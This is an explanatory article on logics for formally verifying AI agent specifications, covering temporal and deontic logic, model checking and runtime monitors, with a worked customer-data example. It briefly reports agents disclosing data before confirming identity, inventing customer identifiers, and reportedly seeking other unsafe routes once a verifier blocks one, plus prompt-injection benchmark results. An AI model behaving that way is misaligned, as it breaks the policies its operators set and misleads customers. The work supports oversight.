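# Choosing a Logic for the Formal Verification of AI Agent Specifications

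## What a specification logic has to do

Formal verification means proving or disproving, by mathematical methods, that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers developed it for circuits, communication protocols and ordinary programs, and some now apply it to AI agents. To do so, they must first write a specification, which states what the agent must, may and must not do. It usually starts in ordinary language, in a policy or a contract, and a machine can do little with it until someone rewrites it in a logic, a formal language with exact rules about when a sentence is true and what follows from it. The choice of logic matters because a rule that takes one line in one logic may be impossible to express in another, or may lead to absurd conclusions there.

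### Agents and traces

Here, an AI agent is a program that chooses actions and carries them out. Most recent agents contain a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind a chatbot. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool-using LLM agent as a model that chooses which tools to call, with what arguments and in what order. The tools are ordinary software that might look up an order, send an email or move money. Each run produces a trace, which is a sequence of states or actions. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each step of a trace as the tool's name, its arguments, its result and the step's position in the sequence. This record leaves out the model's internal reasoning, so a specification over traces constrains the agent's actions but not its reasons for them.

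An agent can be given a rule and still break it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated shop whose written policy required the agent to confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. In one test, a customer wanted to return a camera, and the agent fetched and disclosed the order's details without confirming who was asking, even though a guardrail called DynaGuard, a second language model that judges the first one's output, was in place. When Kamath and colleagues wrote the policies as formulas and blocked every tool call that broke them, conformance rose from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A mechanism that blocks every forbidden call can hardly score anything else, so the 100% measures obedience to the formulas, not whether the formulas capture the policy. When they wrote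 the identity rule as a formula, they chose to add a requirement that the confirmed customer also own the order.

### An agent that handles customer data

Take an agent that answers customers' queries, reads their records and can export data from a company's systems. Six rules apply to it.

1. It never reads a record before the customer has authenticated.
2. It must not export data without approval.
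3. If there was no unapproved export, it must not send an incident notice.
4. If there was one, it must notify the data-protection officer within three steps.
5. Once it holds approval, it may export.
6. After an unapproved export it must tell no one outside the response team, and the officer is outside it.

One fact is also in dispute. The agent has exported data, and two records conflict on whether it had approval at the time.

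Rule 1 fixes an order of events. Rule 2 is a plain prohibition, and rule 4 comes into force only when the agent has already broken rule 2. Rule 5 grants a permission, so no run can violate it, even one in which the agent holds approval and exports nothing. After an unapproved export, rules 4 and 6 conflict, because the agent breaks rule 6 if it notifies the officer and rule 4 if it doesn't. Real rulebooks contain such conflicts. In *Verifiable Autonomy*, Fisher and Dennis verified the decisions of an agent that flies an unmanned aircraft. They found a conflict in the Rules of the Air: one rule requires two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right, and another requires left turns near an aerodrome unless the pilot has other instructions.

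Six letters are enough to write the rules down.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | the customer has authenticated |
| r | the agent reads a record |
| e | the agent exports data |
| w | the agent holds approval |
| u | the agent exports without approval (short for e ∧ ¬w) |
| n | the agent notifies the officer |

The signs ∧, ∨, ¬ and → stand for "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". The incident notice in rule 3 is the message to the officer, so n stands for both. The letters are enough when there is one customer and one export, but they don't record who the customer is or which export an approval covers. Kekatos and colleagues track these details with a variable: for every x, if x is a destructive action, then x had approval at some earlier time.

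Someone must also decide which real-world conditions make each letter true. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) points out that a model's statement that an action is approved is not evidence of approval, and that attempting an action is a different event from completing it. So w must be determined from a record that the agent cannot write itself, and e is true only when data actually leave. If a gate blocks the request, e stays false.

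Neglecting this point can leave a formula without content. Kekatos and colleagues checked five general rules, each of the form "no risky action without earlier approval", against recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material that an agent reads. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks and also 29.3% of the harmless runs. AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals, so the approval condition never held, and the rules flagged every payment, export or deletion, just as a list of risky verbs would have.

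### Formulas and models

*Formal Methods in DAI* (DAI is distributed artificial intelligence), by Singh, Rao and Georgeff, describes a logic as having a language, a proof theory and a model theory. The language determines which strings of symbols are formulas. The proof theory consists of axioms and rules of inference for deriving formulas from other formulas. The model theory gives formulas their meaning. A model is a simplified picture of the reality being described, and a model M satisfies a formula φ, written M ⊨ φ, when φ is true in M.

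In propositional logic, the simplest case, a model is just the set L of basic letters that are true. Three clauses then settle every formula:

- M ⊨ p, for a basic letter p, exactly when p is in L;
- M ⊨ φ ∧ ψ exactly when M ⊨ φ and M ⊨ ψ;
- M ⊨ ¬φ exactly when M does not satisfy φ.

The other connectives are abbreviations: φ ∨ ψ for ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ), and φ → ψ for ¬φ ∨ ψ.

Suppose that L = {a, e} at some step of a run, so the customer has authenticated and the agent exports. Since w is not in L, the model satisfies ¬w, hence e ∧ ¬w, hence u, which means the export is unapproved. The model cannot represent the dispute between the two records, because w is either in the set or not. The model also satisfies r → a, the core of rule 1, and would do so even if a were false, because r is false and an arrow with a false left-hand side counts as true. Singh, Rao and Georgeff warn that this arrow is not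 quite the "if" of ordinary language. The difference is harmless for rule 1, since an agent that reads nothing has not read too early, but it causes real problems for conditional duties such as rules 3 and 4.

A single set of letters describes only one moment, so an agent needs a richer model. A common choice is a Kripke structure. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines this as a finite set of states, some of them initial, with transitions between them and a label on each state that lists the facts true there. In the survey, the states represent the agent's situation (its task, its memory, the calls it has made), the transitions represent its actions, and the labels list facts such as "authenticated" or "budget exceeded". A path through the structure yields a trace. Logics of time, duty and knowledge all build on this pattern but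 differ in what the transitions or links between states represent.

### What follows from what

A set of formulas entails a formula if every model that satisfies the whole set also satisfies that formula; for example, r → a and r together entail a. A set is consistent if at least one model satisfies all of it. A proof system is sound if it derives from any premises only what they entail, and complete if it derives everything they entail. Classical first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists" to the connectives above, has a proof system with both properties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) shows. A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly in every case after finitely many steps.

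Consistency is decidable for propositional logic. The example has five independent letters (u is only shorthand), so a computer can try all 32 models. No algorithm can decide consistency for first-order logic in general, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) concludes that attempts to remove contradictions from a large store of information are not guaranteed to succeed.

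That matters because in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, a property known as explosion. The proof takes four lines for any p and q.

1. p (premise)
2. ¬p (premise)
3. p ∨ q (from 1: if p is true, then so is "p or q", whatever q is)
4. q (from 3 and 2: one of the two is true, and it is not p)

William of Soissons found the argument in the twelfth century, though it is now usually named after the modern logician C. I. Lewis. A shorter proof of the same result uses models. No model satisfies both p and ¬p, so no model makes the premises true and q false, which is all that entailment requires.

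Now let p be w. One record supplies w and the other supplies ¬w. A program that takes both as premises and reasons classically can derive both that the customer had authenticated and that the customer had not. A verifier that does this can certify any property, including ones unrelated to approvals. Logics that block the derivation are called paraconsistent.

### Three ways of checking

Model checking takes a finite model of the agent and a formula, and checks whether every path through the model satisfies the formula. If a path does not, the tool returns it as a counterexample, and the designer often learns more from this than from a pass. The usual algorithm searches for a path that satisfies the negation of the requirement. Fisher and Dennis illustrate it with a small program that picks a number from 1 to 4 and then moves it one step at a time until it reaches 2. The requirement is that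 the number equals 2 at some point. The tool builds one automaton (a finite machine that accepts or rejects sequences) that accepts the program's runs and another that accepts the sequences in which the number never equals 2. It then searches for a run that both accept and finds none, so the requirement holds.

An LLM does not come with a finite description of this kind. Dantas and colleagues report that one can instead model the LLM as a component that may take any available action, so a passed check holds whichever actions the LLM takes. But these models grow very fast as plans get longer, and none of the studies in the survey reached plans of several hundred actions.

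In theorem proving, one describes the system as a formula S and the requirement as a formula R, then searches for a derivation of S → R. The output is a proof, which a second program can check. The method can also handle infinite models. However, a failed search may mean that the requirement is false or only that the prover has not found the right steps, and it does not automatically produce a counterexample. Dantas and colleagues rate theorem proving as the strongest form of assurance in their survey, though so far only for agents whose plans are executable code.

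Runtime monitoring does not need a model of the agent. A monitor processes the events of an actual run as they arrive and returns a verdict. In Ferrando's definition, a monitor has a set of states, a starting state, a list of observations it can receive, a function that moves it from state to state, and a function that gives each state a verdict or none. A monitor for rule 1 can use three states, "not yet authenticated", "authenticated" and "violation". It starts in the first, moves to the second when the customer authenticates, and reports a violation if the agent reads a record before then. It can prevent the read only if it sits between the agent and the tool and gives its verdict before the call goes through.

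Elkoussy and Perez note that a monitor cannot refute "this must eventually happen" while a run is still going, because it might yet happen. The three-step limit in rule 4 avoids this problem, because the violation is final once the third step passes without a notice. But someone then has to define a step. Ferrando observes that such a bound counts the events the monitor receives, so a filter that discards routine events extends the deadline even if the formula stays the same.

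The guarantees also differ in what they cover. A model checker covers every run of a model that may misrepresent the agent, while a monitor checks the agent itself but only on the run so far. Fisher and Dennis, who check the decision-making part of a system separately from its controls, state that they verify what the system chooses to do given its beliefs, not its effect on the world. This limitation matters considerably for rule 2, because an agent proved to export only when it believes it has approval could still make any number of unapproved exports if its beliefs are wrong.

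### The questions for each logic

A specification logic must first be able to express the rule. Propositional logic fails this test because it cannot state an order of events or a permission. Even in a logic that can express the rule, writing it correctly is hard. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated task descriptions into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. Its outputs were well formed 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model and PDDL is not a logic of norms, so these figures should not be applied to present systems. The danger remains, however, that a checker working from a wrong formula will pass an unsafe agent.

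A specification logic has to yield the right conclusions. Suppose we ignore the time limit and write rule 4 as u → n and rule 6 as u → ¬n. Both formulas are true in exactly the models where u is false, so they are consistent but together entail ¬u. The conflict between two duties has become a proof that no unapproved export ever takes place, which nobody who wrote the rules meant. If such an export does take place and somebody adds the fact u, the set becomes inconsistent and every formula follows from it (explosion). The formulas are well formed and a computer can check them quickly, but they misrepresent what "must" means.

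A machine has to be able to check specifications written in the logic in reasonable time. Singh, Rao and Georgeff distinguish a logic that the agent itself uses to reason while it acts, which has to be fast, from one that a designer uses to describe and verify the agent from outside, which has to be expressive. They doubt that one language can serve both purposes. Even a logic used only by the designer has to balance expressiveness against ease of checking. Fisher and Dennis give the example of a shopper who intends to be out of the shop within five seconds if she believes, with a probability above 0.75, that the assistant will at some point want to sell her shoes. This combines probability, belief, another agent's goals, intention and a deadline, and they had no full verification system for such combinations. They add that many requirements are logically very simple.

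## Temporal logic: the order and timing of actions

Temporal logic extends propositional logic with operators for what holds next, later and throughout a trace. Its best-known version is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. LTL describes one trace at a time.

### Linear temporal logic

LTL has two basic operators, X ("next") and U ("until"). Let σ be an infinite trace in which each step is the set of letters true at that step. The connectives ¬ and ∧ work within a step as before, and the remaining clauses are these:

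- σ, i ⊨ p, for a basic letter p, exactly when p is in the set at step i;
- σ, i ⊨ X φ exactly when σ, i+1 ⊨ φ;
- σ, i ⊨ φ U ψ exactly when ψ holds at some step j ≥ i and φ holds at every step from i to j − 1.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first step, and a model satisfies a formula if all its paths do. The other operators are abbreviations: F φ ("eventually") for true U φ, G φ ("always") for ¬F¬φ, and φ W ψ ("weak until") for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

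Rule 1 needs the weak "until". The formula ¬r U a would require the customer to authenticate eventually, which the agent cannot ensure. The formula ¬r W a also allows a run in which the customer never authenticates and the agent never reads a record. G(r → a) is equivalent to ¬r W a as long as a stays true once it becomes true. If customers can log out, ¬r W a allows reads after the logout, while G(r → a) forbids them. The English wording of rule 1 does not make clear which of these two formulas its author meant.

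The deadline in rule 4 needs a bounded "eventually". F≤3 n abbreviates n ∨ X n ∨ XX n ∨ XXX n, so n must hold now or at one of the next three steps.

| Rule | LTL formula |
|---|---|
| 1. No reading before authentication | ¬r W a |
| 2. No unapproved export | G ¬u |
| 3. No notice without an unapproved export | ¬n W u |
| 4. Notice within three steps of one | G(u → F≤3 n) |
| 6. No word to the officer after one | G(u → G ¬n) |

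Rule 5 is missing because it grants a permission, and it is disputed whether a temporal formula can express one.

LTL assumes infinite traces, but an agent's session ends. In 2013, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi defined a finite-trace variant, LTLf. It has the same grammar, but its operators range only over the steps in the trace, and X φ is false at the last step. "Eventually" therefore means "by the end of the session". If the session ends two steps after an unapproved export and the agent has sent no notice, the trace violates rule 4, even though there was no third step. Some formulas also change meaning. On an infinite trace, G F p requires p to hold infinitely often, while on a finite trace it requires only that p hold at the last step.

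Both logics measure time in steps rather than minutes. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) counts each agent action as one step. Tool results and customer messages update the record but don't count as steps. With steps counted this way, rule 4 allows the agent three more actions, however long they take.

### Branching time, probabilities and signals

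Computation tree logic (CTL), which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced in 1981, describes the tree of possible futures from a given state. Each temporal operator is paired with a quantifier over paths, either A (all paths) or E (at least one path). AG φ means that φ holds at every state the system can reach, and EF φ means that the system can reach a state where φ holds. Rule 1 becomes A(¬r W a).

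CTL can express possibilities that LTL cannot. AG EF a means that from every state the agent can reach, the customer can still authenticate. No LTL formula is equivalent to it, because an LTL formula tests each trace separately, and a single trace does not show which other continuations were possible. A runtime monitor cannot check AG EF a either, since it observes only the run that took place. For rule 1, a designer might well check EF r too, since an agent that can never read a record would obey the rule but be useless. Conversely, the LTL formula F G ¬e ("from some point on, the agent exports nothing") has no equivalent in CTL.

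Two further logics replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. Probabilistic CTL (PCTL) bounds the probability of a path formula, so P≥0.99[¬r W a] requires rule 1 to hold with a probability of at least 0.99. Dantas and colleagues found only one system based on probabilities, ProbGuard, in their 38 studies. It learns a Markov chain (a model that assigns a probability to each transition) from recorded runs and warns of likely violations. In tests with household agents, it cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agents still completed 80.4% of tasks. Signal temporal logic (STL) handles real-valued quantities in continuous time and measures by how much a signal meets or misses a requirement. It suits robots better than office software, though it could express rule 4's deadline in minutes.

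### Model checking rule 1

Suppose the customer-data agent has the four states below, and the LLM may take any available action.

| State | Letters true | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| s0: waiting, customer unknown | none | s0, s1, s2 |
| s1: reading a record, customer unknown | r | s0 |
| s2: waiting, customer authenticated | a | s2, s3 |
| s3: reading a record, customer authenticated | a, r | s2 |

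The check has four steps.

1. Negate the requirement. The negation of ¬r W a is ¬a U (r ∧ ¬a): the customer remains unauthenticated up to and including a step at which the agent reads a record.
2. Build an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the negation. Two states are enough. The automaton stays in q0 while both a and r are false, moves to q1 if r is true and a is false, and has no move from q0 if a is true. Once in q1 it stays there. LTL traces are infinite, so the tool uses a Büchi automaton, which accepts a trace if its run passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Here q1 is the accepting state.
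3. Take the product of the model and the automaton. Each product state pairs a state of the model with the automaton's state after reading that state's letters. The product starts at (s0, q0), from which the agent can stay put or move to (s1, q1). A move to s2 drops out of the product, because the automaton has no move when a is true.
4. Search for a reachable cycle through an accepting state. From (s1, q1) the product moves to (s0, q1) and can stay there for ever, so there is one.

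The cycle gives the tool its counterexample:

| Step | What happens | Letters true | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A customer asks about an order | none | q0 |
| 1 | The agent reads the order record | r | q1 |
| 2 and after | The agent waits | none | q1 |

The repair adds a gate that blocks the reading tool until authentication succeeds, which removes the transition from s0 to s1. The product then has only the state (s0, q0), which is not accepting, so Rule 1 holds on every path.

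The computation this procedure needs grows in proportion to the size of the model, but it can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. In practice, the size of the model is the limiting factor. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle 5 to 30 actions. Larger workflows are tractable when a developer has fixed them in advance as a graph. AgentProof, one of the systems they cover, checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second by taking the product of the graph with an automaton for the policy. Of the 18 workflows it checked, 55% failed a policy that required a human gate.

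Like the four-state example, AgentVerify models the LLM as a non-deterministic part of a finite-state machine. Its formulas cover memory, tool calls, skill invocation and required human intervention, and a designer can check each group separately. Dantas and colleagues assign it a high risk of bias, a grade they give to preprints and early work with limited evaluations or unquantified claims. The modelling approach does not depend on AgentVerify's experiment, but the state machine has to match the real software. A proof about the gated model gives little assurance if the software has a second route to the customer records.

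### Verdicts on an unfinished run

A monitor observes only the beginning of a trace. Suppose the agent has just made an unapproved export and has not yet sent the notice. If the monitor evaluated the run as though it had ended there, it would report a violation of rule 4 even though the agent still had three steps in which to send the notice. Reporting "satisfied" would be just as wrong, because the agent might still miss that deadline. A monitor therefore needs three verdicts: true if every continuation satisfies the formula, false if every continuation violates it, and "not yet decided" otherwise.

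| Formula | Becomes finally true | Becomes finally false |
|---|---|---|
| ¬r W a | when the customer authenticates before any read | when the agent reads first |
| G(u → F≤3 n) | never, since another export may follow | when three steps pass without a notice |
| G(u → F n) | never | never |

Rule 4 without its deadline, shown in the last row, stays undecided however long the run lasts. Xiao and colleagues split the undecided verdict in two, depending on whether the trace would satisfy the formula if it ended now. Their system, ContrAgent, treats a missing response as pending during the session, reminds the agent of it at the end, and records a failure if the agent still does not act.

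The same distinction affects what a monitor can enforce. A property is a safety property if every violation of it can, from some step on, no longer be undone. A monitor can prevent such a violation by blocking the action that would cause it. Rules 1 and 2 are safety properties. Rule 4 is also one on infinite traces, because it has a deadline, but blocking is less effective for it. At the third step the monitor can refuse every action except the notice, but it cannot make the agent send the notice, and the session may end without one.

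When rules 4 and 6 are both in force, blocking can leave the agent unable to do anything. After an unapproved export, rule 6 makes the monitor block the notice at every step, and at the third step rule 4 makes it block everything else. ContrAgent's check before deployment misses this conflict because it tests whether a single trace can satisfy all the requirements at once, and a run with no unapproved export satisfies both rules. ContrAgent lets designers attach an assumption to each requirement, but they cannot expose the conflict by assuming the export, because an assumption may mention only the agent's environment and exporting is the agent's own action.

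### Three systems that enforce temporal rules

The same formula can thus be used by a model checker before deployment and a monitor afterwards, which partly explains why temporal logic is so widely used in work on LLM agents. Agent policies are also largely about order, such as authenticating before reading or confirming before paying. Dantas and colleagues classify 13 of their 38 studies (34%) as resting on temporal logic, compared with four for theorem proving and four for graphs and automata. These counts measure how often each approach is used, not how well it works. Five of the 13 studies translate natural language into formulas, and the survey's raters later judged three of those five to be outside its scope because they involve no agent.

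Agent-C (Kamath and colleagues, December 2025) expresses constraints in a small language with the words "before", "after", "for all" and "exists". A constraint can refer to a call's arguments, its result and the current state of the shop's database. When the LLM proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds the call to the trace, translates the constraints into first-order logic, and passes the result to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of values satisfies a formula about numbers, text and other data. If the call would break a constraint, Agent-C penalizes the rejected choice and makes the LLM generate again. With an open-weight model, it can interrupt a call while the model is generating it and replace a single argument. Commercial providers do not expose the token probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C resamples the whole call.

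On τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, conformance rose to 100%, and utility rose too, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Utility here counts only tasks that the agent completes within the policy, so part of the rise comes from tasks that the unguarded agent completed but got no credit for because it broke a rule. Newer models have since superseded both models. Dantas and colleagues give the claim of 100% conformance their lowest grade of certainty because it rests on two studies in narrow domains.

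ContrAgent compiles LTLf formulas instead and doesn't intervene in text generation. After every action, it rewrites each formula to keep only the part that the run still has to satisfy. For example, if an unapproved export requires a notice within three steps and the agent does something else next, the formula then requires a notice within two steps. A check therefore doesn't need more computation as the run gets longer. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, a benchmark of tasks in seven customer-service domains. The written procedures permit some of these tasks and forbid others.

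| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second LLM judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The LLM judge blocked as many forbidden tasks as the formulas did, but it also stopped most of the permitted ones. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the written procedure blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. SOPBench suits the method unusually well because its procedures are published as structured trees of constraints, and the team compiled the formulas from those trees. Two of the three authors work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software.

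ContrAgent did much better on AgentDojo, where the general approval rules of Kekatos and colleagues had raised many false alarms. Its rules block a consequential tool call if the call's target came from a tool's output and is not among the legitimate targets for the task. In replays of recorded runs from 22 models, the rules cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. However, the team took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a deployed monitor would not have. Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no malicious tool call, so no formula about tool calls could have stopped them.

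Neither system checks future actions in advance, so an agent can obey every rule and still reach a point where no permitted action leads to the goal. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the LLM write a plan and verifies it before any tool runs. The plan is a graph whose transitions carry conditions, such as "the customer booked less than 24 hours ago". The rules are first-order formulas over the trace rather than LTL formulas, but they serve the same purpose. One requires every cancellation to follow a check on the same reservation confirming that the customer has not yet flown. Soteria turns the plan and the rules into proof obligations for Dafny, an automated program verifier. If a plan cancels without that check, the proof fails and the LLM has to repair the plan.

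This also helps enforce duties to act later. One of the benchmarks requires an agent to read back any file it writes. A monitor can't make the agent do so, but Soteria can reject any plan that can end successfully without that read. This doesn't help with rule 4. A plan that satisfies rule 2 contains no unapproved export, so it satisfies rule 4 without including a notice. The notice becomes due only once the run has departed from the plan.

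A monitor checks each call during the run, and if it blocks one, the agent can consult the plan for another route. He and colleagues report 100% conformance on 207 tasks with four models. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0% of the airline tasks within the rules, compared with 56.0% for the best rival method, and 90.4% of the retail tasks, compared with 46.5%. On a third set, of long tasks with files and documents, no model scored above 18.6%.

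Most of the gain in conformance came from the monitor. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, verifying the plans raised conformance from 74% to 80%, and the monitor brought it to 100%. The plans contributed more to completing the tasks, at about four times the unguarded agent's cost per task. The team corrected and added rules while auditing its results, so the 100% is conformance to a rulebook it finalized partly after seeing the runs.

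### The verifier tax

One experiment seems to contradict all three systems. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) put a verifier in front of the tools on τ-bench. It intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke the policy, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the policy. Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential single-study finding in their survey, though they give it their lowest grade of certainty. They attribute it to agents looking for other unsafe routes once the verifier has blocked the direct one.

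The experiment's baseline does not fit that explanation. The table shows the share of tasks completed correctly and within the policy, first without a verifier and then with a verifier that had the policy in its prompt.

| Model and domain | No verifier | With verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% |

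Safe success was already close to zero without the verifier, and adding the verifier did not lower it in any of the four settings. The agents' main fault was inventing customer identifiers, which they did even when there was no verifier to evade. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to give personal details, and the agent looked up a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The experiment does show that agents with a verifier used between 2.0 and 2.8 times as many tokens, with very little gain in safety.

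The 94% figure comes from one model in one domain, GPT-OSS-20B in retail. Invented identifiers appeared in 93.7% of that model's retail runs. Both figures seem unlikely to be right unless the verifier failed to detect most of the invented identifiers, and Sah and colleagues concede that tracing where an identifier came from is difficult with this kind of verifier.

Sah and colleagues' verifier is the same small LLM that acts as the agent, under a different prompt, and it checks each action without keeping a record of the session's state. After three consecutive rejections, the system lets the last proposal through, which happened in fewer than 1.5% of the runs with a verifier. Agent-C instead evaluates fixed formulas over the whole trace and makes the LLM generate a call that satisfies them. The two teams also count different things as violations. Sah and colleagues audited every run for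 invented identifiers and missing confirmations, whereas Agent-C's conformance score is based on the policies that its team had formalised.

Stronger models account for part of the gap, but Agent-C also helped a weaker one. With the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on the retail tasks, Kamath and colleagues measured a utility of 25.52% with no guardrail, 9.57% with DynaGuard and 53.31% with Agent-C. DynaGuard, like the LLM judge on SOPBench, made the agent less useful. The evidence so far suggests that guardrails reduce utility mainly when they rely on a second language model's judgment, and much less when they enforce formulas.

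An agent can still satisfy some formulas with an invented identifier. A rule that requires a successful customer lookup before any order is read does not require that the lookup used details the customer gave. Agent-C's condition that the order must belong to the customer found closes much of this gap. Sah and colleagues propose a general remedy, a gate that rejects any identifier that did not appear earlier in the session. This is also a rule about the order of events, but it needs a variable for the identifier, and LTL with a fixed set of letters has none. Soteria has a suitable predicate, which it uses to require that a refund amount derive from an earlier reservation lookup. For identifiers, the trace would also have to include the customer's messages, since a genuine email address usually comes from them.

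## Deontic logic: obligations, permissions and violated duties

Temporal formulas describe what happens on a trace. Deontic logic adds operators for what ought to happen, so "the agent ought not to export without approval" can stay true after the agent has done it. McNamara and Prakken, in their *Introduction* to the field, trace its modern form to a 1951 paper by the philosopher G. H. von Wright. He noticed that obligation and permission are related in the same way as necessity and possibility. Just as "possible" means "not necessarily not", "permitted" means "not obligatorily not". The two pairs differ in one respect, because whatever is necessary is true, but people and programs often fail to do what is obligatory.

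### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic (SDL) adds one operator to propositional logic, O for "it is obligatory that", and defines two more from it:

- Pφ ("φ is permitted") abbreviates ¬O¬φ;
- Fφ ("φ is forbidden") abbreviates O¬φ.

Rule 2 becomes O¬u, or equivalently Fu. A model is a Kripke structure whose states are possible worlds and whose relation links each world to its ideal alternatives. These are the worlds in which all the norms are met. Oφ is true at a world exactly when φ is true in all its ideal alternatives, and Pφ when φ is true in at least one. The relation must be serial, meaning every world has at least one ideal alternative. A world need not be its own ideal alternative, so O¬u and u can both be true at it.

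Four principles govern the operator. RM follows from the other principles.

| Principle | Content | What a specifier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| K | O(φ → ψ) → (Oφ → Oψ) | If a duty to do φ comes with a duty to do ψ whenever φ, there is a duty to do ψ |
| D | Oφ → Pφ | Duties never conflict |
| RN | If φ is a logical truth, so is Oφ | Even an empty rulebook contains obligations |
| RM | If φ → ψ is a logical truth, so is Oφ → Oψ | Whatever follows logically from a duty is also a duty |

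Von Wright rejected RN, but it does little harm in verification because no run can violate a logical truth. D is a much stronger commitment. It is equivalent to ¬(Oφ ∧ O¬φ), and it holds because of seriality. If On and O¬n were both true at a world, an ideal alternative would have to both contain a notice and lack one. A specifier who uses SDL therefore assumes that the rulebook has no conflicts, but rules 4 and 6 in the example conflict.

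Stig Kanger and Alan Anderson formulated SDL in another way. They let v stand for "a violation has occurred" and defined Oφ as "necessarily, if φ is false, then v". An engineer can treat v as a flag in each state. SDL's main weakness is that this flag shows that something has gone wrong, but not how badly.

### Chisholm's paradox

In 1963 Roderick Chisholm described a case in four sentences. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. These sentences are plainly consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others.

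Rules 2, 3 and 4 have the same structure. Leave out the three-step limit and suppose that the disputed export was in fact unapproved.

1. O¬u (rule 2)
2. O(¬u → ¬n) (rule 3)
3. u → On (rule 4)
4. u (the fact)
5. O¬u → O¬n (from 2, by K)
6. O¬n (from 5 and 1)
7. On (from 3 and 4)
8. ¬O¬n (from 7, by D and the definition of P)

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other because SDL allows two ways of deriving a duty and uses the same operator, O, for both results. Deontic detachment (lines 5 and 6) derives a duty from another duty, and its result describes how things would ideally go. Factual detachment (line 7) derives a duty from a fact, and its result concerns what to do now. The genuine conflict between rules 4 and 6 did not cause the contradiction, since the derivation does not use rule 6.

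Lines 1 to 3 are consistent but already entail ¬u, as with the propositional versions of rules 4 and 6. They yield O¬n, which excludes On by D, and rule 4 then excludes u.

Two other ways of writing the rules also fail, because each makes one rule redundant, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* shows with a parallel example about a broken promise. If the specifier moves rule 4 inside the operator and writes O(u → n), the formula doesn't yield On once the export has happened. It also follows from rule 2 alone, because u is false in every ideal world, and so does O(u → ψ) for any ψ, including "the agent deletes its logs". If the specifier instead rewrites rule 3 as ¬u → O¬n, it follows from the fact u, which makes the left-hand side false.

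Dropping axiom D removes the contradiction, but On and O¬n still both hold, and in any logic of this family such a pair makes everything obligatory (deontic explosion). Even without that problem, O¬u and On combine into O(¬u ∧ n), a duty both to make no unapproved export and to report one. Deontic logicians call this the pragmatic oddity.

The paradox matters in practice because SDL fails just when rule 4, a contrary-to-duty obligation, comes into force, and specifications need obligations of this kind. Commercial contracts set out what a supplier owes after a late delivery, and incident plans cover what staff must do after a leak. McNamara and Prakken cite work by Khosla and Maibaum that uses deontic logic to specify the corrective actions of fault-tolerant systems, whose designers know that some failures will occur.

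*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) traces the failure to SDL's division of worlds into ideal and non-ideal. A run with an unapproved export and a prompt notice is not ideal, but it is better than a run with the export and no notice. SDL cannot rank one above the other.

### Three further paradoxes

Ross's paradox comes from RM. If someone ought to post a letter, then in SDL he ought to post it or burn it, because "he posts it" entails "he posts it or burns it". Likewise, On yields O(n ∨ e), a duty to notify the officer or export data. A verifier that checked only this derived duty would wrongly accept a run in which the agent responds to a leak by exporting more data instead of notifying the officer. The specification still contains On, so the danger arises mainly when one component passes derived duties to another without the original duties.

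James Forrester's paradox of the gentle murderer (1984) starts from three sentences: Smith ought not to kill his mother; if he kills her, he ought to kill her gently; and he kills her. The same problem arises for the agent if we add the rule u → Og, where g means that the agent makes an unapproved export in encrypted form. After an unapproved export, Og follows. Since g entails u, RM gives Ou, which contradicts rule 2. A verifier would wrongly accept the unapproved export as fulfilling a duty.

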